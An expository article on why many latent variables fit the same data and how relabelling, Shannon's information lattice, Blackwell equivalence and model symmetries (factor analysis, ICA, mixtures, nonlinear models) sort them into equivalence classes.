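# Treating latent variables as equivalence classes under relabelling and symmetry

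## What is a latent variable, and why do the same data allow many?

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model posits to explain data. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations among tests of mental ability by a single hidden factor, general intelligence, as Farouni (2017) recounts in *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models*. Latent variables are now also used in economics, medicine and machine learning, where image generators turn lists of hidden numbers into pictures. The values of a latent variable are part of the model rather than the recorded data, and many different choices of the variable usually fit the same data.

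Some of these choices differ only in name. One researcher may call two groups of patients 1 and 2 while another calls them 2 and 1, with no change in the patients themselves. Statisticians and physicists commonly put choices that differ only in this way into one class, then compare classes. How much this helps depends on how many of the competing latent variables are renamings of one another, and on how the rest differ.

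### Observables, latents and generative models

An observable is a variable whose values are in the data. A latent variable is harder to define, and Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, showed that the usual definitions disagree about ordinary cases. He took a questionnaire with three questions on morale and three on the sense of belonging, where each answer partly influences the next. Under the popular "local independence" definition, a variable is latent if the observables are independent of one another once its value is fixed. Because the answers influence each other directly, morale and belonging do not count as latent, though they would if that influence stopped. Bollen found this counterintuitive. Under his own definition, a variable is latent if the sample contains no values for it. Temperature, for example, was latent until accurate thermometers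 came into use.

Bollen's broad sense has a practical advantage: local independence becomes a condition that a modeller may impose or leave out. (Recent work calls it mediation.)

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observables and latents together. It works like a recipe with two steps. Draw a value λ of the latent variable with probability P(λ), then draw the data x with probability P(x | λ). To find out what the recipe predicts about the data alone, one adds up over all the hidden values:

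P(x) = Σ P(λ) P(x | λ), summed over λ.

The same data allow many latent variables because the latent variable disappears in the sum. Two models with different latents fit equally well when their sums agree for every possible x, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) point out that some indeterminacies in both modern neural generators and older linear models would remain even with infinite data.

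*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that this problem is common in models of yes-or-no responses, such as the answers to a test. In the simplest version, each person has a hidden ability z, and the chance of a correct answer to question j rises with β_j + α_j z, where β_j reflects how easy the question is and α_j how strongly it responds to ability. If the distribution of ability in the population is unknown, then for almost every setting of the α's and β's, a change in that distribution can exactly offset any sufficiently small change in the α's and β's, leaving the predictions the same. Recruiting more people does not reduce this ambiguity, but asking more questions does. Under regularity conditions, the gap between settings that give the same predictions is at most a constant times exp{−c(log p)²}, where p is the number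 of questions and c is a positive constant. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p.

Different latents can also fit the data nearly equally well, and with finite data this is often as much of a problem as an exact tie. For example, if 1,000 coin flips give exactly 500 heads, a model in which the coin is fair makes that result only about 1.22 times as probable as a model in which it lands heads 51% of the time. That is too little evidence to reject the 51% model, although enough flips would distinguish the two.

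### Measuring what one variable reveals about another

To say whether two latents carry the same information, one needs a measure of information. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads is seldom surprised, and a two-headed coin has none. Only probabilities enter the formula. Repaint the faces of the coin and its entropy stays where it was.

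Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, a listener has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards the odds are nine to one in favour of the side the friend named, so H(coin | report) is 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when Y determines X. H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) can differ. If X is the results of two fair coin tosses and Y is the result of the first, then H(Y | X) = 0, because X includes Y, but H(X | Y) = 1 bit, because the second result is still unknown.

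Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The mutual information between the coin and the unreliable friend's report is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the friend never erred and 0 if the friend guessed without looking. Unlike conditional entropy, mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the report reduces uncertainty about the coin by as much as seeing the coin reduces uncertainty about the report.

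### Classes, orbits and invariants

A rule for what counts as the same sorts things into separate classes only if it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Such a rule is called an equivalence relation, and the classes are called equivalence classes. For example, suppose two real numbers x and y count as the same when y = x or y = −x. This rule is reflexive because every number equals itself. It is symmetric because if y is x or −x, then x is y or −y. It is transitive because if x is the same as y, and y is the same as z, then z is x with its sign changed at most twice, which is either x or −x. The rule therefore puts each number in exactly one equivalence class, such as {3, −3}, {0.5, −0.5} or {0}.

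Transitivity is the property that fails most easily. Suppose two numbers count as the same when they lie within 1 of each other. Then 0 counts as the same as 0.8, and 0.8 as the same as 1.6, but 0 does not count as the same as 1.6, so this rule cannot divide the numbers into separate classes.

We can also get the classes {x, −x} from two transformations, leaving a number unchanged and flipping its sign. Together they form a group, meaning a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, contains an inverse for each member, and contains the result of performing any two in succession. Flipping the sign twice, for example, is the same as doing nothing. The orbit of a number is the set of everything the group can turn it into, so the orbit of 3 is {3, −3}. The orbits of a group are always equivalence classes, because doing nothing gives reflexivity, inverses give symmetry, and performing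 two transformations in succession gives transitivity.

If we treat each class as a single object, the set of these objects is called the quotient. Here it can be pictured as the number line folded at zero, with −3 lying on top of 3. To do arithmetic, we usually choose one number from each class, called a representative. The non-negative member is the natural choice, though the non-positive one would also work. An invariant is a quantity with the same value for every member of a class. The absolute value |x| and the square x² are invariants, but x + 1 is not. The absolute value also differs from class to class, so it identifies the class. A constant such as 7 is an invariant too, but it is useless for telling classes apart because it has the same value for all of them.

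The model of test answers allows the same sign flip. Reversing the sign of everyone's ability z and of every slope α_j leaves each product α_j z unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Cui and Xu therefore compare slopes through products such as α_i α_j, which don't change when all the slopes change sign. We can tell from any representative whether question 3 responds more strongly to ability than question 5, because that depends only on the absolute values of their slopes. But we can't say whether a high z means a capable student until someone fixes the sign. More generally, Xi and Bloem-Reddy group together all settings of a model that give the same distribution of observables, then check whether each intended use gives the same result for every setting in the group. If it does, the ambiguity doesn't affect that use.

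The same construction can also be applied to the *values* of a latent variable. In *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (2026), the latent variable is a string of yes-or-no attributes. Strings that give the same distribution of responses form one class, which any of its members can represent. For example, the attributes could be skills tested by two questions, one requiring skill 1 and the other requiring both skills 1 and 2. A student with only skill 2 then performs exactly like a student with neither skill.

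### Two sensors and five candidate latents

A small example brings these notions together. Nature tosses two fair coins, independent of each other, and the results are the bits A and B. Two sensors each pick up both bits. Each sensor also adds a noise bit of its own, N₁ or N₂, from a further fair and independent coin. The noise does not corrupt A or B; it only rides along with them. Each sensor then outputs one of eight symbols, which stands for its three bits:

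X₁ = (A, B, N₁) and X₂ = (A, B, N₂).

The data are pairs of readings, each a single symbol. Each reading has an entropy of 3 bits, and the pair has a joint entropy of 4 bits. Their mutual information is 2 bits because the sensors have only A and B in common. What hidden variable should a model include to explain the agreement?

The obvious choice of latent is the pair (A, B). Another modeller might write the pair as a colour, with red for 00, green for 01, blue for 10 and yellow for 11. Others might use (A xor B, B), where "A xor B" is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, or keep only A. Someone could even use the whole first reading, X₁, including its noise. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that this last choice trivially satisfies local independence, because once X₁ is fixed, it has no variation left that could be correlated with X₂.

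| Candidate latent Λ | Entropy of Λ | Left unknown about Λ, given (A, B) | Left unknown about (A, B), given Λ | Still shared by the sensors, given Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour code | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A xor B, B) | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| First reading X₁ | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The pair, the colour code and the xor version are rewritings of one another. This is clear for the colours. The xor version maps the four values 00, 01, 10 and 11 of (A, B) to the distinct values 00, 11, 10 and 01, and a second xor with B recovers A. Latents that determine each other exactly are isomorphic, as the zeros in the two middle columns show. Looking at one component at a time can still mislead a reader, because the first entry of the xor version is a fair bit, independent of B, that reveals nothing about A by itself. Two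 latents can also have equal entropy without being isomorphic. A and A xor B have one bit each, but knowing either gives no information about the other.

A alone carries less information than the pair, and whether it fits depends on what else the model contains. Suppose the model treats the sensors as independent once A is fixed. It then predicts that they will disagree about B half the time, but they never do. It spreads its probability evenly over 32 pairs of readings when only 16 occur, so each new observation halves its likelihood relative to the model with (A, B). After ten observations, its likelihood is 1,024 times smaller. But if the modeller lets the second reading depend directly on the first as well as on A, the predictions are perfect, because the direct dependence accounts for the agreement about B.

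By contrast, the first reading, X₁, contains too much information. It determines A and B, but it also includes N₁, which has nothing to do with the second sensor. The second reading, X₂, would fit equally well, but it is a different latent because X₁ does not determine N₂.

As *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) notes for causal models, one can always create more candidates by adding hidden variables that influence no observable, which leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, a model of the sensors could include the weather on Neptune. Some definitions would allow fewer candidates. Farouni suggests, as a working definition, that a latent variable should remain uncertain after one has seen the data. This would exclude all five candidates in the table, because the error-free readings determine every one of them. If the sensors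 sometimes misread A and B, the pair and all its rewritings would remain uncertain, so the definition would allow them.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered the same problem for whole systems of the world that make all the same predictions. Not every such rivalry is a real conflict. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter in a book on ethics, sets aside theories that differ only in notation, such as one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and explanations at different levels, such as a psychological and a physiological account of the same behaviour. The sensor example includes both kinds. The colour code and the xor version differ from (A, B) only in notation. A alone, the pair and the first reading are at different levels: each is a function of the next, and no change of notation turns one into another.

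When several latent variables fit the same data, we can ask to what extent they differ only in name, and what is left once we remove those differences.

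## When are two latent variables the same under different labels?

Two latents Λ₁ and Λ₂ are isomorphic, like the pair (A, B) and its colour code in the sensor example, when neither leaves anything unknown about the other:

H(Λ₁ | Λ₂) = H(Λ₂ | Λ₁) = 0.

If two latent variables are functions of each other, with Λ₂ = g(Λ₁) and Λ₁ = f(Λ₂), their values match one to one. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) gives a short proof. Applying g and then f returns every value of Λ₁ to itself, so g cannot map two different values to the same one. The joint probability table therefore has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column.

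Values with probability zero don't count. Suppose someone glues the two coins together so that they always match. A and B are now isomorphic, even though their definitions haven't changed, because the combinations 01 and 10 no longer occur.

### A latent without its labels

Li and Chong (2007), in *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, give the example of a message that one person sends in English and another passes on in German. If the translation is faithful, the message is the same, so a definition of information should not depend on the language. A variable's labels are like the language. Removing them leaves a partition of the possible states of the world, which is a division into non-overlapping groups. Two states are in the same group if the variable has the same value in both.

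Leaving the noise bits aside, the world of the two sensors has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The variables from the example divide them as follows:

- A: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- B: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- A xor B: {00, 11} and {01, 10}
- (A, B), the colour code and (A xor B, B): each state by itself

When every state has positive probability, two variables are isomorphic exactly when their partitions are the same.

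*Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) applies the same idea to computer programs. One program returns 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, another returns "Even" or "Odd", and a third returns 1 for even numbers and runs forever on odd ones. All three give the same partition of the numbers, so the definition by partitions does not distinguish them. But a person waiting for the third program's answer on an odd number never learns that the number is odd. No computer can translate the third program's behaviour into that of the first, so Hunt and colleagues rank the third program below the other two.

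For continuous variables, the usual tool is a σ-algebra, which here means the collection of all events whose occurrence the variable's value determines. For A, these are "A is 1", "A is 0", the event that always happens and the event that never does. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) notes that when the states can be listed one by one, σ-algebras and partitions correspond exactly. With a continuum of states, this correspondence can fail. For a random number between 0 and 1, one σ-algebra consists of every event that either includes only countably many numbers or leaves out only countably many. These events separate any two numbers, so the matching partition puts each number by itself. But the σ-algebra does not contain "less than one half", and all its events have probability 0 or 1.

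No ordinary random variable produces such a collection. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) notes that random variables generate only measurable partitions, for which the correspondence holds up to events of probability zero. For continuous latents, *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses transformations that need to be invertible only outside a negligible set.

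### Shannon's lattice

Entropy cannot identify these classes, since A and B both have 1 bit. Shannon raised the problem in 1953, writing that two sources may have the same entropy but "certainly they are not producing the same information". He defined the actual information in a source as what it shares with everything obtainable from it by "reversible encoding operations", and called this an information element. Li and Chong formalise an information element as a class of isomorphic variables. Shannon's note, which Riess retyped and annotated in *Lattice Theory of Information*, never became well known. Hunt and colleagues found about 150 citations of it and report that all but ten were meant for his 1948 paper on communication.

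Shannon also ordered the elements. One element is above another if the first determines the second, which means that the first has the finer partition. The pair (A, B) is above A, and A is above a constant. The order is partial because neither A nor B determines the other. But any two elements have a lowest element above both and a highest element below both, so the order is a lattice.

The lowest element above two variables is the pair of them. The highest element below them, which Shannon called their common information, is the most detailed variable that one could compute from either alone. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* describes how to find it by drawing a dot for each value of each variable and joining two dots if those values can occur together. Each connected cluster of dots is one value of the common information.

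For the two sensors, a reading of X₁ connects to a reading of X₂ only if they agree about A and B. This gives four clusters, so the common information is (A, B), or any relabelling of it. Here it is 2 bits, the same as the sensors' mutual information, but common information is usually less than mutual information. For the fair coin and the friend who reports it wrongly one time in ten, every combination of coin and report can occur, so all the dots form one cluster and the common information is zero, even though the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The report is evidence about the coin, but only a constant is a function of the coin and also a function of the report.

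One cannot always divide an element into separate pieces. A xor B shares nothing with A or with B individually, yet the pair (A, B) determines it completely. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses this case to show that the lattice is not distributive, meaning that a variable can share more with a pair than with its two members separately. This also means that "the rest of the pair, apart from A" has no unique meaning, because A together with either B or A xor B determines the full pair, and B and A xor B are independent of each other.

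The lattice can have further structure, such as a distance between elements (the variation of information), but it does not determine which level a modeller should choose.

### How many candidates does relabelling remove?

Suppose a modeller builds a latent variable by giving each of four states one of four labels. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to do this, but they produce only 15 distinct partitions of the states, because many of them differ only in their labels.

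| How the latent groups the states | Partitions | Functions into four labels | Entropy, if the states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Three together, one apart | 4 | 48 | 0.81 bits |
| Two pairs | 3 | 36 | 1 bit |
| One pair, two apart | 6 | 144 | 1.5 bits |
| All four apart | 1 | 24 | 2 bits |
| Total | 15 | 256 | |

It takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits to pick out one of the 256 functions, but only 3.9 bits to pick out one of the 15 partitions. With ten states and ten labels, there are 10¹⁰ functions and 115,975 partitions, so picking one out takes 33.2 bits for a function and 16.8 for a partition. (The partition counts, 15 and 115,975, are Bell numbers.) In both cases, about half of the bits needed to pick out a function are used only to choose its labels.

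The figure of one half depends on the number of labels and states. With unlimited labels, there would be infinitely many functions of four states but still only 15 partitions. If there are always as many labels as states, the share of bits removed falls towards zero as the number of states grows. For 100 states, 664 bits fall to about 384, a reduction of 42%.

The number of partitions grows rapidly with the number of states. If we include both noise bits, the sensor example has 16 states and 10,480,142,147 partitions. One of them is the first reading, X₁. Few of the others would interest anyone, but relabelling alone gives no reason to discard them.

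### Latents that the data do not determine

The latents counted above are all functions of the state. For many other latent variables, such as a student's ability, each value λ gives only a distribution of the observables, P(x | λ).

We can therefore replace each value by its distribution over the observables. For example, three hidden types of patient might have recovery probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If recovery is the only observable, the first two types give the same predictions, so they merge, and the new latent has two values, "recovers with probability 0.9" and "recovers with probability 0.2". This loses no information about recovery, because once we know the probability, knowing the original type doesn't improve our prediction. It also removes the names of the types. The result is a canonical form, a standard version that is the same however the modeller labelled or duplicated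 the values. If someone adds the weather on Neptune to the latent (A, B), the canonical form removes it, because it doesn't affect the predictions.

The canonical form depends on which observables we include. Suppose the latent is X₁, which has eight values. If both sensor readings are observables, each value gives a different distribution over them, so the canonical form keeps the noise bit N₁. If only the second reading is an observable, the eight values give only four different distributions, and the canonical form is (A, B) up to labels.

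David Blackwell used this construction to compare experiments in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment produces an outcome whose distribution depends on which of N states the world is in, and that state is unknown. Blackwell replaced each outcome with its likelihoods under the N states, scaled to add up to one. These are the probabilities a person would assign to the states after seeing the outcome if they had started with equal odds. He called the result the standard experiment, which doesn't change if it is standardised again, and proved that it allows the same expected losses as the original in every decision problem.

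To apply this to latent variables, we treat the observable as the unknown state and the latent as the outcome. The starting odds are then the model's probabilities for the observable instead of equal ones. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) notes that any starting odds will do if they give every state a positive probability, so this change doesn't affect the comparison. Two latents are Blackwell equivalent when their canonical forms have the same values with the same probabilities. Someone whose decision depended on the observable would then gain equally from learning either latent.

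We can also describe this without decisions. One experiment is at least as informative as a second exactly when adding noise to the first one's outcomes can reproduce the second. Economists call this garbling. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that the two descriptions agree even when the number of outcomes is infinite.

Blackwell's construction also shows how many classes remain. Any probability distribution over standardised outcomes is possible, provided that its average equals the starting odds. For latents, the average must equal P(x), and infinitely many distributions usually satisfy this. Suppose the observable is a single fair coin, and a hidden bit makes the probability of heads 0.5 + s half the time and 0.5 − s the other half. Every s from 0 to 0.5 predicts a fair coin, but each gives a different canonical form, so no relabelling connects any two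 of these latents. The latent is a function of the coin only at the two extremes, since it reduces to a constant at s = 0 and is the coin itself at s = 0.5.

Two models can produce the same distribution of outcomes even when their latent variables are not relabellings of each other. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example. In one model, the first hidden value occurs three-quarters of the time and produces outcome u with probability 2/3 and outcome v otherwise, while the second always produces v. In the other model, the two hidden values are equally likely, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. Both models produce u and v equally often, but relabelling cannot turn hidden-value probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 into 1/2 and 1/2.

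### Three senses of "the same"

Blackwell equivalence is weaker than isomorphism, even when there are no duplicate values to merge. Suppose two friends look at the same fair coin, and each independently reports it wrongly 10% of the time. The coin is the observable, and the two reports are latents. Each report has the same joint distribution with the coin, so the two are Blackwell equivalent. But they are not isomorphic, because they disagree 18% of the time and H(report 1 | report 2) is 0.68 bits rather than zero.

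The difference matters to anyone who can hear both reports. After one report, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain. A second friend's independent report reduces this to 0.26 bits on average, while hearing the first friend repeat the report leaves it unchanged. Blackwell's comparison does not capture this difference because it uses only the distribution of each experiment separately, as *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains.

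Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, found the condition under which one signal is more valuable than another whatever else a person may know. Every value of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine the value of the other signal. Neither friend's report meets this condition. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, proved that Blackwell's classes do not form a lattice, because two classes may have no lowest class above both. In Shannon's lattice, the lowest class above two reports is that of the pair. But what a pair reveals depends on how the reports are correlated, which Blackwell's classes do not specify.

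It may not even be clear whether latents in two separate models are isomorphic. Each model gives the joint distribution of its own latent with the data, but neither gives a joint distribution of the two latents, so H(Λ₁ | Λ₂) is undefined until we specify one. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) shows that when one experiment is more informative than another, we can always correlate them so that the first determines the second. In larger collections of experiments, we cannot always do this for every such pair at once. If both latents are functions of the data, the data determine their joint distribution, and two latents with the same joint distribution with the data have the same partition.

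A still weaker sense of sameness comes from symmetry. In the sensor example, swapping the first two bits of each sensor's readings, so that (0, 1, N₁) becomes (1, 0, N₁), leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but exchanges A and B. The two coins are therefore symmetric counterparts, but they are not isomorphic, since H(A | B) = 1 bit. They also have different joint distributions with the original readings, because A = 1 rules out any reading that starts with 0 and B = 1 does not.

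| Pair of latents | Each determines the other | Same joint distribution with the observables, up to labels | A symmetry of the observables carries one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) and the colour code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two friends' reports, with the coin as observable | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | No | No | Yes |

Each condition in the table implies the ones to its right. Isomorphic latents have the same joint distribution with the observables once we match their labels. Latents with the same joint distribution in this sense are related by a symmetry, namely the trivial one that leaves the observables unchanged.

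Grouping by symmetry removes many more candidates than relabelling does. If all four states are interchangeable, only the sizes of the groups matter, and the 15 partitions fall to five types, one for each way of grouping the states in the earlier table. For ten states, 115,975 partitions fall to 42 types. But this step merges variables that carry different information. The type with two pairs contains A, B and A xor B, any two of which are independent, so learning B tells a person nothing about A. The symmetry also depends on the probabilities. If A equalled 1 in 60% of tosses while B stayed fair, swapping A and B would change the distribution of the data, but the colour code would still be a relabelling of (A, B).

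## How do a model's symmetries leave its latent variables undetermined?

In the sensor example, one can check by hand that swapping the two coins is a symmetry. Models with continuous latents often have infinitely many symmetries, each of which turns a latent variable that fits the data into another that fits equally well. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved a theorem that gives all of these symmetries for a large family of models.

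In these models, the latent value z has a distribution called the prior, and a function f called the generator turns z into an observation x, sometimes with added noise. Before fitting a model, the modeller chooses which priors and generators to allow. According to the theorem, those two choices determine how much about the latent variable will remain undetermined, however much data the modeller collects.

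### Two tests for a transformation

Suppose that model a, with generator f_a and prior P_a, predicts the same distribution of data as model b, with generator f_b and prior P_b. Take a latent value z from model a and generate the observation f_a(z). The latent value that produces the same observation in model b is

T(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

T translates the latent values of one model into those of the other by applying one allowed generator and then the inverse of another. It also carries P_a to P_b. When z is drawn from P_a, the resulting observations have the same distribution as those of model b, so applying the inverse of f_b to them gives latent values with distribution P_b.

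Conversely, if T = f_b⁻¹∘f_a carries an allowed prior P_a to an allowed prior P_b, models a and b make the same predictions. Model a draws z from P_a and outputs f_a(z), which equals f_b(T(z)). Since T(z) has distribution P_b, this is the same as applying f_b to a draw from P_b, which is how model b produces its data.

An indeterminacy transformation is a change of the latent space that the model class can absorb without changing the distribution of the observables. The theorem says that the indeterminacy transformations are exactly those that pass both tests:

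{f_b⁻¹∘f_a, for allowed f_a and f_b} ∩ {transformations that carry one allowed prior to another}.

A model with one latent number might have generators of the form x = s·z, where s is any non-zero number. Then f_b⁻¹∘f_a multiplies z by s_a/s_b, so multiplication by any non-zero number passes the first test. If the standard Gaussian is the only allowed prior, only multiplication by 1 or −1 also passes the second test. If the modeller allows a Gaussian prior with any variance, multiplication by any non-zero number passes both tests.

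Indeterminacy transformations need not form a group. If the slope s can only be 1, 2 or 3 and the prior's variance is free, doubling z is an indeterminacy transformation, but doubling it twice is not, because no two allowed slopes have a ratio of 4. Models with the same predictions still form equivalence classes here, but the classes are not the orbits of a group.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that every generator is injective, meaning it never sends two latent values to the same observation. Without injectivity, f_b⁻¹ does not exist, so there is no translation between the models. Injectivity also makes the translation unique, except on negligible sets. The generators must also all have the same range, so that model b can decode whatever model a produces.

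Since T is one-to-one, it only renames values, even if it scrambles the coordinates. The theorem therefore provides no comparison between candidate latents that carry different amounts of information, such as the single coin A and the pair (A, B).

Two different distributions of f(z) must also stay different once the model adds noise. Additive Gaussian noise meets this condition, but the noise in yes-or-no data usually doesn't. If z sets the probability of heads for a single coin flip, the data reveal only the average of that probability. This is why, in the earlier example, a hidden bit could shift the coin's probability by any s from 0 to 0.5 and the model would still predict a fair coin. Xi and Bloem-Reddy expect the condition to fail for most models with discrete data and continuous latents, so their theorem does not cover the model of test answers.

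Finally, the modeller must allow every prior to be used with every generator, because the reverse half of the proof combines a pair of generators from one test with a pair of priors from the other.

### Rotation, order and scale

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on intelligence, assumes that x = Fz + noise, where F is a matrix and z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian variables called factors. Only invertible linear maps pass the first test, and of these only rotations and reflections preserve the standard Gaussian.

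Suppose z₁ is verbal ability and z₂ is mathematical ability. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A psychologist could call them general ability and a leaning towards words, and adjust F so that the model predicts the same test scores as before. Any other angle of rotation would work equally well. With ten factors, there are 45 such angles.

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes this freedom by assuming that the hidden components are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. This works because of a theorem of Darmois, which Squires and Ravikumar use in their proof. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. So if a linear map produces new components that are also independent, each non-Gaussian component can appear in only one of them, and the map can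 only reorder and rescale the components.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand corner, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the new coordinates are no longer independent.

ICA leaves the scale of each component undetermined because the modeller usually requires only that the components be independent and non-Gaussian. Doubling a component then turns one allowed prior into another, and halving the matching column of the generator keeps the data unchanged. Factor analysis does fix the scale, because its prior gives each factor a variance of 1. Doubling a factor would raise its variance to 4, which the prior does not allow.

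Requiring each component to have variance 1 fixes its scale but not its sign. A model with d components still has d! possible orders and 2^d choices of sign, which gives 2^d·d! variants, or 3,715,891,200 for ten components. Squires and Ravikumar count only the orders, but reversing a component's sign also keeps its variance at 1.

A modeller could go further and fix the whole distribution of each component. If every distribution were asymmetric, and no two were identical or mirror images of each other, the identity would be the only linear map to pass the second test. The data would then determine every component, but the modeller would have to assume a great deal about the components beforehand.

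### When the latent leaves the observation uncertain

In a Gaussian mixture model, the latent variable is a group number from 1 to K, and each group has its own Gaussian distribution of observations. These distributions overlap, so no injective generator maps the group to the observation. Squires and Ravikumar extended the theorem to many models of this kind.

The models considered here generate data from a latent variable in two steps. The first applies an injective function, which can differ from model to model. The second is a random step that all the models share. In a Gaussian mixture, the function maps the group number to a mean and a covariance, and the shared step draws an observation from the Gaussian with those parameters.

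The shared step must map different input distributions to different data distributions. Gaussians meet this condition because a finite mixture of distinct Gaussians can be split into Gaussian components in only one way. The two tests then apply to the group numbers, and every renumbering passes both. The only ambiguity in a mixture with K groups is therefore which of the K! labellings to use.

The condition excludes the earlier pair of models, one with hidden-value probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and the other with 1/2 and 1/2. Those models divide the randomness differently between the latent and its link to the data, and no shared random step fits both. When the condition holds, along with some requirements on continuity and on which latent values can occur, the data determine the model up to a group G if every transformation that passes both tests belongs to G. This criterion is only sufficient,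 so some members of G may not correspond to any real ambiguity.

Squires and Ravikumar also apply the criterion to dictionary learning, which is closely related to the sparse autoencoders used to look for concepts inside neural networks. The model has more concepts than observed dimensions, but at most s concepts are active at once, and the observation is a linear function of the active ones. If every set of 2s columns of the generator's matrix is linearly independent, the concepts are determined up to reordering and rescaling. Sparsity rules out rotations here, as non-Gaussianity does in ICA, because a rotation would usually turn one active concept into several. The condition is hard to check for a trained model because finding the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns is NP-hard, though lower bounds on that size are practical to compute.

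| Model | What remains open | With ten components or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Rotation and reflection | Infinitely many variants, with 45 free angles |
| Linear ICA, free variances | Order and scale | Infinitely many variants, with 10 free scales |
| Linear ICA, unit variances | Order and sign | 3,715,891,200 variants |
| Gaussian mixture | Group numbers | 3,628,800 variants |

### Why nonlinear models leave more freedom

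All these results severely restrict the generator or the latent variable. Suppose instead that a modeller wants to explain people's heights and weights with two independent latents and allows any injective generator. One solution uses a person's height percentile as the first latent and their weight percentile among people of the same height as the second. The two are independent because the second is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, and together they determine both measurements.

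The modeller could equally well start with weight, so that the latents are the weight percentile and the height percentile among people of the same weight. If height and weight are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, someone at the 95th percentile for height and the 50th for weight has latents of 95 and 17 when the model starts with height, but 50 and 97 when it starts with weight. Both versions fit perfectly, and one can build them for almost any continuous data, so we can't tell which latents are right from their independence alone.

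A nonlinear model has far more than two solutions. If two latents are independent standard Gaussians, rotating every point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves their joint distribution unchanged, because the distribution is the same in all directions. The angle can be almost any function of the distance, whereas a linear model allows only one angle for all the points. Using non-Gaussian latents doesn't remove the ambiguity, since one can transform each component into a Gaussian, apply the rotation, and then undo the transformation.

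Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this kind of non-uniqueness for nonlinear ICA in 1999. According to *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020), most later results on uniqueness covered only linear models until about 2016, when researchers began to use additional observed variables.

### How side information narrows the choice

Suppose that the data come from two hospitals and each record includes the hospital's name. The generator is the same in both. The modeller fixes the prior as a standard Gaussian in the first hospital, and as the same Gaussian shifted by 3 along z₁ in the second. An indeterminacy transformation must now preserve both densities, and therefore also their ratio, which is

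exp(3z₁ − 4.5).

This ratio is different for every value of z₁, so the transformation cannot change z₁. Stirring changes z₁, so the second hospital rules it out. The transformation can still rearrange z₂, but a third hospital with a shift along z₂ would prevent that too. Only the identity would then remain, however complicated the injective generator is. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove a general version of this result for a broad class of fixed priors.

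The result is weaker when the modeller learns the priors from the data, just as ICA leaves more undetermined than factor analysis. In Yi and colleagues' model, each hospital, or other observed attribute, multiplies the latent density by the exponential of a linear function of z. If these functions vary in every direction, the data determine the latent up to an affine map, which is a linear map with a possible shift. If they vary in only some directions, this holds only for the part of the latent along those directions, and the rest can change almost arbitrarily.

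Khemakhem and colleagues use a similar comparison without assuming that the latents are independent. In their model, the density of x given an observed variable y is proportional to exp(−f(x)·g(y)), where neural networks compute the feature vectors f(x) and g(y). Taking the log of the ratio of the densities for two values of y gives an equation that is linear in f(x). With d features and d + 1 suitably different values of y, these equations determine f up to a linear map and a shift. Further conditions, such as making the features non-negative, reduce the linear map to reordering and rescaling. Khemakhem and colleagues call this strong identifiability, a term that Xi and Bloem-Reddy reserve for models in which the identity is the only remaining transformation.

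A second view of the same latent, such as a caption for each image, can also reduce the ambiguity. A transformation of the latent then remains possible only if it arises from both the allowed image generators and the allowed caption generators, so a simple model of one view can restrict a complicated model of the other.

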